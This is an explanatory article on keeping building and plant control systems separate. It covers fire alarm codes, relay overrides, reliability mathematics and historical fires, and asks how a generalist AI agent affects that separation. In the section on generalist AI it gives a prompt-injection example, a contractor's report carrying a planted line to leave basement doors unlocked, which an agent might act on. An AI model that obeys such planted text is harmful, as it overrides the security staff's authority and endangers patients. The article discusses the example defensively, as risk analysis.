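# Deliberate separation of control systems as a safety measure, and the effect of generalist AI on it

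## What does it mean to keep control systems apart?

Deliberate separation is a safety measure in which engineers keep a site's automatic systems from affecting one another, so that one fault, intruder or bad decision cannot disable them all. In a large building, these systems usually include fire protection, security, heating and cooling, and electric power. Each is a control domain, meaning a set of sensors, controllers and actuators that serves one function under one decision-maker. The separation between domains can be physical, logical or organisational. Refineries, nuclear plants and aircraft use it too. General-purpose AI has made the subject more pressing, because a single AI system that reads from several domains and acts on them can connect equipment that is not wired together.

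### Control loops and supervision

Operational technology (OT) is the usual name for computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology that handles records and email. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US standards institute NIST counts building automation and door access systems as OT, along with factory controls.

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of a room. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and works out a correction. An actuator (a valve, a motor, a circuit breaker) makes the correction, and the sensor measures the result. If the room's temperature drifts from the set point, the controller signals a box in the ductwork to let in more or less air. Door locks work similarly. A badge reader sends a credential to a door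 controller, which checks it against a central server and either unlocks the door or leaves it locked.

Some control systems rely on a person to close the loop. A sensor may only report that a server room is too hot, and someone in a control centre then switches on a spare air conditioner. NIST still classes this kind of human-in-the-loop system as OT.

A supervisory layer often sits above the individual loops. A supervisory controller collects data from many local controllers and sends them new set points, and the local controllers move the valves. On a hot afternoon, the supervisory controller might lower the set point for the chilled water, and every room loop that draws on that water would then adjust. In a building, the supervisory software is the building management system, which mainly coordinates heating, cooling and ventilation.

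This division of labour limits damage because a fault in one local controller need not stop the others. A fault in the supervisor, however, can affect every loop that accepts its set points, and the technology allows one supervisor to cover several domains. NIST describes building automation systems that span ventilation, fire, electricity, lighting and door access, so some domains were commonly joined before anyone proposed adding AI.

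### The example hospital

A fictional eight-storey hospital serves as an example. It has wards on the upper floors, operating theatres on the second and most of the heavy equipment in the basement. It has four control domains, one of which is heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC).

| Control domain | Main sensors | Main actuators | Decision-maker | Job in the battery room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
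| Fire | Smoke and heat detectors | Alarms, suppression valves | Fire safety officer | Detect a fire and put it out |
| Security | Badge readers, cameras | Door locks | Head of security | Keep unauthorised people out |
| HVAC | Temperature and airflow sensors | Fans, dampers, chillers | Facilities engineer | Keep the batteries cool |
| Power | Voltage and current meters | Breakers, transfer switches | Electrical engineer | Disconnect a faulty battery |

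Batteries in the basement power the theatres and intensive care when the public grid fails, until the diesel generators start. They give off heat in use and can catch fire if they get too hot, so the battery room needs cooling, a cut-off switch, fire detection and suppression, and a locked door.

Suppose that one battery starts to overheat. The HVAC system should increase the cooling. If that fails, the power system should disconnect the battery, although the theatres then lose part of their reserve. If smoke appears, the fire system should release its suppression gas, and the HVAC system should stop its fans because moving air would carry the gas away. The door system should keep visitors out, let a technician out and let firefighters in. The right action for each of these four systems depends on what the other three are doing.

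### Three kinds of separation

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines physical separation in its safety and security glossary as separation by geometry (such as distance or orientation), by barriers, or by both. In the hospital, the main fire alarm panel is on the ground floor and its cables run up through their own shaft, so a fire among the power cables does not immediately burn through the alarm cables.

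Logical separation concerns signals and functions rather than locations. Electropedia (2014) defines the electrical engineering version, *functional isolation*, as preventing the operation or failure of one circuit or system from influencing another. The hospital's door controllers and fan controllers share the same network cables, but the network equipment blocks messages between the two groups, which engineers call network zones. If a fan controller breaks and sends faulty messages, they don't reach the doors.

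Organisational separation divides authority. NIST lists management authority among the possible grounds for dividing a network, along with location, level of trust and how critical a function is. In the hospital, only the head of security and her staff can change the door schedules. A facilities engineer who wants the basement doors open during a repair has to ask them. This is slow and sometimes annoying, but it prevents the engineer's mistake or stolen password from unlocking the pharmacy.

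A site can have one kind of separation without the others. Two cables that carry unrelated signals through the same tray are logically separate, but a fire in the tray will destroy both. Two control panels at opposite ends of a building are physically separate, but if they share an administrator's password, someone who steals it can operate both. Regulators often define separation vaguely or inconsistently, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety Classification for I&C Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (I&C stands for instrumentation and control). The paper divides separation into four parts: physical separation, electrical isolation, functional independence and independence of communication.

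Process plants are a well-known example of combining physical and logical separation. Many have a safety instrumented system, which automatically brings the plant to a safe state and is distinct from the system that runs it day to day. According to NIST, engineers historically built the safety system to stand alone, with no network connection to the plant's other systems. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate, partly so that operators can see safety information on their ordinary screens. The safety system must still meet the same international standard.

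Engineers separate control systems to make them independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Electropedia's entry on *functional independence* (2017) defines a strict form of this, freedom from any mechanism by which a failure could affect the correct operation of more than one function. That standard is hard to meet because separate cables and separate passwords remove only some mechanisms. A flood, or a programming error shared by two products, can still produce a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several systems at once.

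### Redundancy and diversity

Separation is easy to confuse with two other precautions, redundancy and diversity. In everyday engineering, redundancy means having two of the same thing, so that the second can take over from the first. Diversity means having two of different kinds. The IAEA defines redundancy more broadly, to include both identical and diverse alternatives. It gives the working principle, manufacturer, design team and operating conditions as examples of what can differ between diverse systems.

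If the hospital installs two identical cooling units in the battery room, it has redundancy. If a bearing wears out in one unit, the other keeps running, but a design flaw may stop both on the same hot day. If one unit uses chilled water from the central plant and the other has its own refrigerant circuit, the hospital has diversity, and the same flaw is less likely to affect both. Neither arrangement guarantees separation, because both units could still get their power through the same breaker.

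Redundancy and diversity provide more than one way to do the same job. Separation keeps one system from interfering with another, whether or not they do the same job. For example, a fire alarm and door locks do different jobs, but there are still good reasons to keep a fault in one from disabling the other.

### Safety and security

Safety roughly concerns accidents and security concerns adversaries, though the IAEA acknowledges that no exact line divides them. It uses "security" for intentional acts that could cause harm and "safety" for harmful consequences whatever their cause, so a fire started by a saboteur falls under both. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, define the terms more narrowly in guidance on AI in OT written with seven partner bodies: safety means physical safety, and security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity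 and availability of information and information systems.

Safety analysts often work from the frequency of random events, such as how many times a year a type of valve sticks. But the IAEA considers likelihoods in security very unlikely to be quantifiable, because they usually depend on what people decide to do. For example, an attacker might wait until the backup is out for repair.

### How domains meet without a data link

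Domains that exchange no messages can still affect each other through air, heat and electric current. Smoke is the standard example. ASHRAE's *Fire and Smoke Control*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, says that fire specialists have long regarded ventilation systems as dangerous openings in a building's walls and floors, because ducts and fans can carry smoke a long way. The traditional response is to shut the system down when a fire starts. This stops the fans from spreading smoke, but rising hot gas and wind pressure still move it through the ducts.

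Klote (1993) explains in *Air Moving Systems and Fire Protection* that a ventilation system can switch to a special smoke-control mode instead of shutting down. An engineer whom ASHRAE interviewed for *Defend in Place* describes how this can begin in a modern hospital: an alarm in one zone closes that zone's supply and return dampers, so that smoke does not reach the supply fans and circulate through the building. Designers added this link between the fire and HVAC systems on purpose, because the air that the HVAC system moves can already carry smoke from a fire.

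Power and door locks are connected in a similar way. Greene (2018), in *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, distinguishes locks that unlock when they lose power (fail-safe) from locks that stay locked (fail-secure). The difference affects people trying to enter, since most locks of either type let people leave freely. If a breaker trips in the hospital's basement, a fail-safe lock without a backup supply leaves the battery room open to anyone, while a fail-secure lock keeps out a firefighter who has no key. For hospital units where patients' clinical needs justify locking them in, Campus Safety's *The Lowdown on Codes for Electrified Locks in Healthcare Facilities* reported in 2015 that codes in most cases required the doors to unlock on a fire alarm and on a power failure. In those cases, a fault in the power system affects security by design.

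A fire at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh shows several of these connections at once. It broke out early on a Sunday in April 1977, in a basement switchgear room of the 22-storey building, which dates from 1932. In *Air for Smoke Control*, Taylor (1978) traced the smoke sideways through empty electrical conduit to a corridor near the lifts, then up a lift shaft to the top of the building. The outdoor temperature was near freezing, and in cold weather warm air rises strongly through a tall building's shafts, which engineers call the stack effect. Staff moved an estimated 165 patients down the stairs, and 22 nurses reportedly suffered from smoke inhalation and exhaustion.

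The same room held equipment from other domains. The fire destroyed some of the fire alarm wiring. It also destroyed the switch that should have transferred the lower floors' lighting and other small circuits from normal to emergency power, so the area from the third floor to the basement went dark. Roughly 60% of the emergency power lines for the upper floors also ran through the room, and two of the 13 operating rooms lost power. The hospital's central control system had begun printing abnormal conditions at about 6:09, about 36 minutes before a telephone call reported smoke. Taylor therefore recommended audible alarms or a second printer where somebody was always on duty.

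The fire shows that fire detection, lighting and emergency power can fail together just because their cables run through one room, although a single fire in an old building cannot show how common such failures are. The fire was allegedly arson, but smoke from an electrical fault would have taken the same route.

### Generalist AI, agents and prompt injection

A generalist AI is an AI system that can work in many domains without being built specially for each one. Most are based on a large language model, a program that learns from large quantities of text and can respond to requests in ordinary language. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools as well as producing text. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and take actions, using tools to search the web,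 query databases or call other software. If an agent uses one of those tools to change a set point, it becomes part of a control system.

Suppose the hospital's management installs an agent to save energy and organise maintenance. It reads battery temperatures, badge records, fire alarm logs and emails from contractors. It can change cooling set points, issue work orders and schedule doors to open. The agent sits above the fast local loops, roughly where a supervisory controller would be, and those loops keep running as before.

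The agent differs from the conventional controller that cools the battery room. That controller has a temperature reading, a set point and a valve, and it cannot open a door. Within its specification, the same readings always produce the same output, which the IAEA calls deterministic behaviour. A language model may respond differently to the same input because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, engineers usually build in some randomness. The agent can also do things that no fixed controller could. It might notice that a battery began to warm up an hour after a contractor badged into the room, find the contractor's note about a loose fan, and send someone to look.

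Reading the note exposes the agent to prompt injection, an attack that a thermostat does not face. Someone plants text in material an AI reads, and the AI treats it as an instruction. A contractor's report might contain a line telling the reader to leave the basement doors unlocked overnight. A person would probably find this odd and call security, but an agent may schedule the doors to open, even though the report reached it as a maintenance record and its author has no authority over locks. The two agencies name prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI. They also describe language models as typically working in business networks, possibly on data exported from the OT side, rather than close to the equipment. The hospital's agent has more access than that, since it can both read from and act on two of the domains, HVAC and security.

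Whether the hospital should install it depends on three questions. How many failures and attacks does separation prevent? How, and how much, does a generalist AI weaken that separation? And when do the gains from joining the domains justify the protection the hospital gives up?

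## Which building systems must be kept apart, and which must be connected?

Rules on separating building systems mostly concern the fire alarm, which has to work while other equipment is failing. Some owners forbid their designers to combine it with any other system, but also require it to stop fans, recall lifts and unlock doors. Designers can meet both requirements if control runs only one way, from the fire alarm to the other systems.

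### The Veterans Affairs rule

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals across the country, does not allow its designers to combine a fire alarm with building automation, energy management or security systems. Downtime in any of those systems would also put the fire alarm out of service, according to the Veterans Health Administration's *Fire Protection Design Manual* (2023). Fire alarm cables must also run in their own conduit.

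The rule is at least 15 years old, since VA (2011) used nearly the same wording in its standard construction contracts. It is still in the manual's ninth edition, which VA's *Design Manual Index* (2024) lists as the department's fire protection manual. It applies to new construction, and older hospitals may use it as guidance.

Ordinary maintenance also causes downtime. If the example hospital ran its fire alarm on the same computer as its building management system, a software update to the ventilation schedules could leave eight floors without smoke detection until the computer restarted.

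A wiring fault can have the same effect. Security Sales & Integration's *When Alarm Contractors Can’t Comply with NFPA 72* describes a control unit that a testing laboratory had certified, or "listed", for combined burglar and fire alarm use. A short circuit shut down the unit's auxiliary power and its single data circuit, so the burglar alarm side disabled the fire alarm. One product doesn't show how common such faults are, but it does show that certification doesn't always prevent them.

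### Combination systems under NFPA 72

Most American buildings follow a more permissive rule, NFPA 72. This is the fire alarm code of the National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body whose codes become binding when a government or agency adopts them. The code does not limit which systems a designer may combine with a fire alarm, according to *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems*, an article in the US trade magazine *Consulting-Specifying Engineer*. But fire functions must take priority over everything except mass notification, because a message about a terrorist attack, for example, may be more urgent than a fire alarm.

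The 2025 edition gives life safety signals the highest priority in a combination system, followed by property protection signals, reports of faults in either, and then all other signals (Security Sales & Integration, *Fireside Chat*, 2025). A law or another code can change this order.

Even when signals are ranked, a broken fan controller can fill a shared cable with faulty messages. The code therefore requires a listed barrier gateway between the fire alarm panel and the other systems to prevent them from interfering with the panel or controlling it. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How to properly integrate fire alarm systems and HVAC systems* sets out the 2016 edition's other conditions. Routers and servers that carry critical fire signals must be listed for fire service or meet a set of performance tests. Among other things, they need backup power, alarm functions must start within 10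 seconds of detection, and the panel must show a failure of critical equipment within 200 seconds. Some local officials share VA's caution and still refuse any integration with the fire alarm.

A traditional barrier gateway passes information one way. An engineer at a building automation workstation can see that an alarm has gone off on the third floor, but can't acknowledge or silence it, or reset or reprogram the panel. The hospital's AI agent would have the same limits if it got its fire alarm logs through such a gateway.

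The code already allows exceptions for remote maintenance. The draft for the 2022 edition (NFPA, 2020) let a technician reset or silence a fire alarm remotely, but only in the part of the system that staff had taken out of service, and only if a qualified person on site enabled it. The connection had to close after an hour without activity, and someone at the panel had to be able to cut it at any time.

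In draft revisions for the 2025 edition, NFPA (2023) acknowledged that this kind of access was inconsistent with a one-way gateway. It noted that a gateway in networking is a two-way device that protects the equipment behind it by other methods, and the committee moved its cybersecurity provisions towards that broader meaning. The change matters because a device that physically cannot carry commands inward gives firmer protection than one whose software has to recognise and block them.

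The 2025 edition also made cybersecurity compulsory, whereas the 2022 edition had mostly offered advice. *Cybersecurity and Fire Alarms* (Hammerberg, 2025) describes three security levels based on how exposed a connection is. The lowest suits a panel that has no internet connection and communicates with its detectors over two wires in the manufacturer's own protocol. The middle level suits devices that use internet protocol on a dedicated network, and the highest suits a module that sends alarms over the internet. A system needs no minimum level if it has no equipment that can connect to a network and no software configuration that can be uploaded.

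The code also grades how closely fire data may mix with other traffic:

| Shared pathway | Treatment of life safety data |
|---|---|
| Level 0 | May mix with other data, without priority |
| Level 1 | May mix with other data, but takes priority |
| Level 2 | Stays segregated from other data |
| Level 3 | Uses equipment dedicated to life safety, with a gateway or firewall at any outside connection |

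VA's rule is closest to Level 3. Human access matters as well as wiring, so the NFPA draft had owners review every electronic account once a year to maintain least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires.

Many buildings will follow older editions of NFPA 72 for years. The International Building Code, the model for much US building law, won't refer to the 2025 edition until its own 2027 edition, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *What you need to know about the 2025 edition of NFPA 72*. Federal projects may need to comply sooner, because agencies typically apply whichever edition is newest when they sign a design contract.

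### Connections that fire safety requires

The fire alarm's first purpose is to alert people, but its second is to act on the building. The Veterans Health Administration gives designers a matrix of what each detector must trigger. These are some of the entries that affect other systems:

| Trigger | Required action | System affected |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector in an air duct | Close the fan's dampers and stop the air handler | HVAC |
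| Smoke detector at a lift | Recall the lift | Lifts |
| Heat detector in a lift machine room | Shut down the lift and disconnect its power | Lifts and power |
| Area smoke detector, manual alarm or sprinkler flow | Open certain locked exit doors on the fire floor | Security |
| Kitchen hood suppression | Disconnect the cooking fuel | Kitchen equipment |

If a network failure cuts a VA building off from the rest of the campus, its own fire alarm must still be able to stop the fans, recall the lifts and release the doors.

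A small fire in a five-storey apartment building in New York State shows why the link to the fans matters. A tenant put a towel over the air intake of a first-floor clothes dryer, and the towel smouldered. Smoke entered the ductwork and set off corridor detectors on the fourth and fifth floors, prompting an evacuation of the building. The smoke had dispersed by the time firefighters arrived, and they could not find its source until the tenant found the burnt towel. Consulting-Specifying Engineer argues that properly installed and maintained smoke detectors in the ducts could have kept the smoke from reaching the upper floors.

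Lifts need a connection to the fire alarm system for two reasons. The first is recall, which takes them out of normal service and sends them to a floor where firefighters can use them. The second is to cut the power when there are sprinklers in the shaft or machine room. Water could short the electrical equipment or wet the brakes, so the lift safety code requires the main power to go off before or as the water arrives. Consulting-Specifying Engineer describes two ways to do this, with a water-flow sensor or with heat detectors beside the sprinklers. The US Department of Defense required the flow sensor, whereas the Department of Veterans Affairs uses heat detectors.

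Lift recall is important enough that some buildings have a fire panel just for that purpose. According to Security Sales & Integration, under the 2025 edition of NFPA 72, a building that does not need a full fire alarm can use a small dedicated control unit instead.

### How one alarm takes over the fans

Suppose a bin catches fire on the hospital's fourth floor, and the ventilation system draws smoke into the return duct.

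1. A detector in the duct senses the smoke and signals the fire alarm panel.
2. Within 10 seconds, the panel switches a relay, an electrically operated switch mounted close to the fan's controls.
3. The relay opens the fan's control circuit and the fan stops, even if the HVAC controller is still commanding it to run. The relay also overrides the fan's manual switch, so a mechanic who left that switch in the wrong position has not disabled the fire response.
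4. A second relay cuts the power to the dampers, and springs close them.
5. The HVAC controller reports a loss of airflow. It may keep sending its start command, but the command cannot close the relay.
6. After firefighters have cleared the floor, someone resets the alarm at the fire panel. The relays return to normal and the HVAC controller can run the fan again.

Designers can wire the relay so that a broken wire also stops the fan. NFPA 72 then does not require the panel to monitor that wire, because a break already produces the safe result. But a failed relay can stop a fan without the fire panel showing an alarm or fault. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integration* describes how a building engineer with a hot room may call the HVAC contractor and wait for a diagnosis, only to learn that the fire alarm contractor has to fix the relay.

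Suppose instead that the fire panel and the HVAC schedule both wrote to one "fan on" setting in the building management system. If the panel set it to "off" at 5:50 a.m., the schedule would set it back to "on" at 6:00. A programmer could give the fire command priority, but the fire response would then depend on the building management software running correctly. With the relay, a crash in the HVAC software can't restart the fan or affect the smoke detectors and sounders.

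The protection is deliberately one-sided, so a false fire alarm will still stop the ventilation. Designers usually accept this because a stuffy ward is safer than a smoky one. The rules can differ where stopping the air creates its own hazard. For example, the Veterans Health Administration allows exhaust systems in pharmacy cleanrooms for hazardous drugs to stay on. An override also won't work if the equipment it controls is broken, such as a damper that has jammed open.

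### Locked doors

A hospital's head of security wants to keep people out, while its fire safety officer wants to make sure people inside can leave. Most doors can do both because they lock only from the outside. Doors that hold people in are harder. NFPA 101, the National Fire Protection Association's code on safe escape from buildings, allows them only under listed conditions, and the Veterans Health Administration explains the list in the 2021 edition.

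One option is a lock that releases when a sensor detects someone approaching from inside or when the fire alarm sounds. VA warns that either event also lets people into the secured area. The matrix limits this risk by opening doors only on the floor where the fire started. In theory, an intruder or a patient could also open a door by pulling a manual alarm. In psychiatric areas, VA requires manual alarms that need a key or have locking covers.

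Psychiatric wards may also lock exits because of patients' clinical needs. VA's conditions for these doors rely on staff, whereas the rule that Campus Safety reported in 2015 for most codes relies on automatic release. Staff must be able to get patients out quickly, for instance by remote control within sight of the door or with keys that they carry at all times. Card readers are acceptable only if a mechanical key can also cut the lock's power without going through the card system's electronics, so that a nurse can still open the door if the card system crashes during a fire.

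That backup depends on the nurse having the key. VA notes elsewhere in the manual that staff in hospitals with newer security systems often carry swipe cards instead of keys.

Children's wards may lock their exits to prevent abductions, but under stricter conditions. The building must have sprinklers throughout, and the ward must have either complete smoke detection or a constantly staffed point inside it from which someone can unlock the doors. The locks must open if they lose power. Smoke detection and sprinkler flow must each release the locks independently, so that one failed trigger does not trap people inside. In all these cases, the security system may hold the door shut, but something outside it must be able to open the door.

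### Bushby's case for integration

In *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems with Building Automation and Control Systems*, Bushby (2001) argued that relays were no longer enough. Bushby, who worked at NIST, advocated BACnet, a communication standard ASHRAE developed to let building equipment from different manufacturers exchange data. BACnet represents each device as a set of standard objects. For example, a temperature sensor becomes an "analog input" with a present value and alarm limits that any other BACnet device can read.

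Bushby's strongest argument concerned smoke control. Relays suit ventilation systems in which fans are either on or off and dampers are either fully open or fully closed. Many newer systems save energy by varying the fan speed and adjusting the airflow to each room. If the fan starts while the dampers are shut, the pressure can damage the ducts. Most fire panels could not control the order in which dampers open and fans start, so Bushby proposed that the panel send a single command to enter smoke control mode and leave the details to the HVAC controllers.

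He also wanted systems to share information. A new type of air sensor might detect both stale air and signs of fire, and would be easier to afford if the ventilation and fire systems both used it. Door access systems that track people's locations could show firefighters where to search and which dangerous areas were empty.

Bushby accepted that a gateway gave the fire alarm the protection it needed. The fire equipment stayed on one side and used its own protocol, while other systems could get information from it without interfering. But he objected that this limited what integration could achieve. With a strictly one-way gateway, for example, the HVAC system could read a fire sensor, but the fire panel could not read the door records that might locate a trapped patient.

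Bushby proposed instead connecting the systems more fully and using routers and bridges to filter traffic, as businesses did on their office networks. He thought this could effectively eliminate interference and guarantee the fire alarm enough network capacity in an emergency. His argument was weaker on security. He himself pointed out that many workstations would be able to send messages to fire equipment, and that few products used BACnet's methods for checking who had sent a message.

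Building systems have been integrated furthest in smoke control. Consulting-Specifying Engineer describes building automation systems that receive a digital alarm through a gateway and then take sole control of the fans and dampers. One gateway can replace hundreds of relays and input sensors. But the automation system must be listed as smoke control equipment and meet the same reliability standard as a fire alarm, because the code regulates the connected part of the HVAC system as a fire safety system.

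Elsewhere the change has been slower. Some manufacturers sell listed two-way gateways, but strict codes have kept most communication one-way. A Consulting-Specifying Engineer article on the 2016 code still described separate systems as current practice and simple relays as the traditional link between fire alarms and HVAC. These sources are consultants' accounts rather than surveys, and they do not show that fire panels commonly use door records to find people.

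Smoke control run by software can also fail in a new way. Engineers can adjust the fan speed for each smoke zone during testing, which helps when too much air pressure in a stairwell makes the doors hard to open. But someone can later change the same settings and make the smoke control ineffective, so Consulting-Specifying Engineer advises owners to restrict access to the settings and log every change. If the hospital ran smoke control this way, its agent's permission to adjust the cooling would have to exclude those settings.

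## How much protection does independence buy?

Building codes specify which systems designers must keep apart. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants also use a method called layers of protection analysis to estimate how much risk the separation removes.

A safety layer is a system that can by itself stop a hazard from becoming an accident. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when the hazard arises. The analyst estimates how many times a year a given hazard arises, then multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each layer to get the expected number of accidents a year.

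### The battery room

Suppose a battery in the hospital's basement overheats. Three layers can prevent an uncontrolled fire: an automatic cut-off that disconnects the battery, an alarm that brings staff to the room, and the gas suppression system. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Event | Illustrative value | Frequency of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| A battery overheats | 0.1 times a year | 0.1 a year (once in 10 years) |
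| The cut-off fails | Probability 0.1 | 0.01 a year (once in 100 years) |
| The alarm and staff response fail | Probability 0.1 | 0.001 a year (once in 1,000 years) |
| Fire suppression fails | Probability 0.01 | 0.00001 a year (once in 100,000 years) |

The figure for staff is a common assumption. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. It accepts one in a hundred only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, so the hospital could not claim the lower failure rate just by installing a louder alarm.

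The cooling system is not on the list because a cooling fault may have caused the battery to overheat. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives other conditions that a layer must meet before an analyst can count it. For example, the site must test it regularly, protect it from tampering and control any changes to it.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. If the cut-off and the alarm rely on the same temperature sensor, and a faulty sensor is the only reason either fails, then the alarm fails whenever the cut-off does. One of the 0.1s drops out of the calculation, and uncontrolled fires become ten times as frequent, at 0.0001 a year, even though each layer is as reliable as before.

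### The beta-factor model

Most pairs of systems fall between complete independence and complete dependence. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the effect of their shared failures.

Take two redundant channels, such as two temperature sensors, either of which can trigger the cut-off. Each fails on demand with probability p, and b is the share of those failures that have a common cause. A common cause disables both channels at once, with probability bp. Without one, each channel must fail for its own reasons, with probability (1 − b)p. The chance that both fail is approximately:

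P = ((1 − b)p)² + bp

If p is 0.01 and there are no common causes, P is 0.0001. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the first term falls to 0.000081 but the second adds 0.001, so P rises to about 0.0011, which is about eleven times as high.

Common causes matter more when the individual channels are reliable:

| Failure probability of one channel | Both fail, b = 0 | Both fail, b = 0.1 | Increase |
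|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 1.8 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 101 times |

Adding a third sensor lowers the chance of total failure by only about 7% when p is 0.01 and b is 0.1, because in this model a common cause disables all three. Without common causes, the third sensor would cut that chance a hundredfold. Creef's *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems* cites a textbook that similarly concludes that common causes make adding channels pointless beyond some number.

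The value of b is hard to estimate. Creef describes a 2015 study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which searched six facilities' maintenance records for common causes of dangerous, undetected failures in sensors and actuators. The researchers found more of them than handbook estimates implied. They did not study controllers, so their figures do not directly apply to two systems that share a computer.

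A coupling factor is a feature that exposes several components to the same cause of failure. Hardware, procedures, working conditions and personnel can all be coupling factors. In the hospital, two sensors from different manufacturers could fail together if one technician calibrated both with the same faulty instrument. HSE also tells plants to consider shared power supplies and wiring routes.

### What IEC 61511 requires

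IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, limits how much protection a plant can claim from the control system that runs it day to day. The plant may count that system as a safety layer, but must assume it has a failure probability of at least 0.1.

Kenexis uses a fired heater to explain another limit. A flame heats liquid as it flows through tubes, and if the flow stops, a tube can overheat and burst. The routine control system's flow controller might cause the loss of flow, but the same system also carries the alarm for hot tubes and can turn the flame down to a minimum. The standard lets the analyst count only two of these three roles. If the flow controller caused the problem, either the alarm or the turned-down flame can count as a layer of protection, but not both. If a separate pump failed instead, both can count.

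The limit is consistent with results from fault tree analysis, a more detailed method that works out which combinations of component failures could cause an accident. In Marszal's own analyses, two functions can share a processor and still reduce risk by a factor of 100, provided they share nothing else. They can't reach a factor of 1,000, because the processor itself can fail. A backup processor on "hot standby" doesn't solve this, because it takes over only when the system detects that the first one has failed, and the two share some parts.

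Clauses 9.5 and 11.2.4 deal with separation directly. Clause 9.5 of the 2004 American edition requires engineers to check that common-cause failures are sufficiently unlikely, both among the safety layers and between those layers and routine control. They must consider independence, diversity and physical separation. (The edition that Kenexis discussed in 2025 numbers this clause 9.4.)

Clause 11.2.4 covers plants whose routine control system does not itself meet the safety standard, which is the usual case. Engineers must keep the control system separate from the safety system and independent of it "to the extent that" it does not compromise the safety system. Notes to the clause allow the two systems to exchange information. They can also share devices if engineers show that a failure of routine control would not disable the safety functions.

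### Does "independent" mean physically separate?

Engineers disagree about how much sharing this wording allows. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes four common designs:

| Design | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No network, controller or engineering workstation |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation |
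| Common | A controller, sometimes with separate processors inside it |

When the association wrote, integrated designs were becoming more common, but few plants used a common controller.

Luis Duran of ABB, which sells an integrated system, argued that "effective" separation was enough. In Automation World's *Process Automation* (2015), he said safety layers had to be independent but could still be coordinated, since operators need information from both the control and safety systems in an emergency. ABB's product ran control and safety on different controllers that shared a network, operator screens and engineering tools. The consultancy ARC listed lower engineering, training and maintenance costs among the advantages of such systems, and a higher risk of common-cause failures among the drawbacks.

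Duran also cited a study of control system incidents that traced 43% of them to the specification and another 15% to design and implementation. Physical separation would not prevent many of these errors, because two separate systems can both be built to the same mistaken specification. But the study does not show that integrated systems are as safe as separate ones.

One argument for physical separation is that engineers adjust routine control constantly, while the safety system mostly sits idle until something goes wrong. Summers, in *The evolution of plant automation*, estimates that more than 90% of a typical plant's input and output signals belong to routine control. If the two systems are combined, people have to access the safety equipment much more often and are more likely to change it by accident. By Summers's test, the systems are independent if either could fail completely while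 the other kept working.

McCrea-Steele (2009), in *Integrating control and safety*, argued that only physical separation and diversity could guarantee independence. He also warned that merging the systems could create new costs that cancel the savings. Suppose a plant counts its routine control system as a layer of protection with a failure probability of 0.1. If merging invalidates that claim, the safety system has to become ten times more reliable to compensate, which may require extra sensors and more frequent tests.

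McCrea-Steele's employer, Invensys, surveyed more than 200 people at chemical, oil and gas companies, and 78% said they kept control and safety strictly separate. This shows what plants preferred at the time, but none of these articles compares accident rates, so they don't show whether plants with separate systems had fewer accidents. ABB, Invensys and Creef's employer, HIMA, also all sold control or safety systems.

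The two sides agreed on more than their language suggests. McCrea-Steele accepted shared information and operator screens, and Summers accepted a link that lets the control system read safety data but not change it. A plant can therefore show its operators control and safety data together without running both systems on one controller. The hospital's fire alarm gateway gives the facilities engineer the same kind of combined view.

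It is harder to decide whether the two systems should share engineering tools. Sharing them saves money, but Creef asks whether a bug or a human error in a shared configuration tool could damage both systems. Certification doesn't answer this question, because the certificate covers the safety system on its own.

The cost argument against separation is weakest for a common controller. Summers writes that if the systems are not independent, the plant must manage all of its routine control to the safety standard, which is expensive and makes changes harder. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a book chapter on combined designs, says that justifying one often takes extensive analysis, which usually leads to complete separation anyway.

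### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled safety systems together with their backups. Two reactors were running at full power while workers used a candle to check for air leaks around cables that passed through a wall. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they found a strong draught, pushed polyurethane foam into the gap and tested it again, and the flame set the foam alight.

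The workers tried to put out the fire by beating it with a flashlight, stuffing rags into the hole and using extinguishers. The local fire department arrived within an hour and a half, but plant staff considered water too risky and did not allow it until about 7 p.m. The fire was out 45 minutes later, after burning for nearly seven and a half hours.

The Browns Ferry fire damaged about 1,600 cables, of which 628 were safety-related. American nuclear plants typically have two redundant sets of safety equipment, and the fire affected both. According to *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost many of its own. The water in Unit 1 fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. Operators lowered the pressure in the reactor so they could cool it with a makeshift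 arrangement using a condensate booster pump.

Some of the damage came through indicator lights. An NRC study of fire-damaged cables explains that these lights showed operators the state of the plant's power supply. Designers had put resistors in the circuits to isolate the lights from the safety equipment, but they had not considered the insulation burning off a whole tray of wires. Current flowed backwards from the lights to the power panels and kept circuit breakers open, which cut off power to safety equipment. Staff restored some of the power by disconnecting the lights. The cables for the lights had not been separated because nobody had recognised their circuits as a threat to safety equipment.

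The fire also made the control room's displays unreliable. One panel indicated that all the emergency cooling pumps were running, although conditions in the reactor did not require them. Investigators could not establish whether the pumps had started or the panel was wrong.

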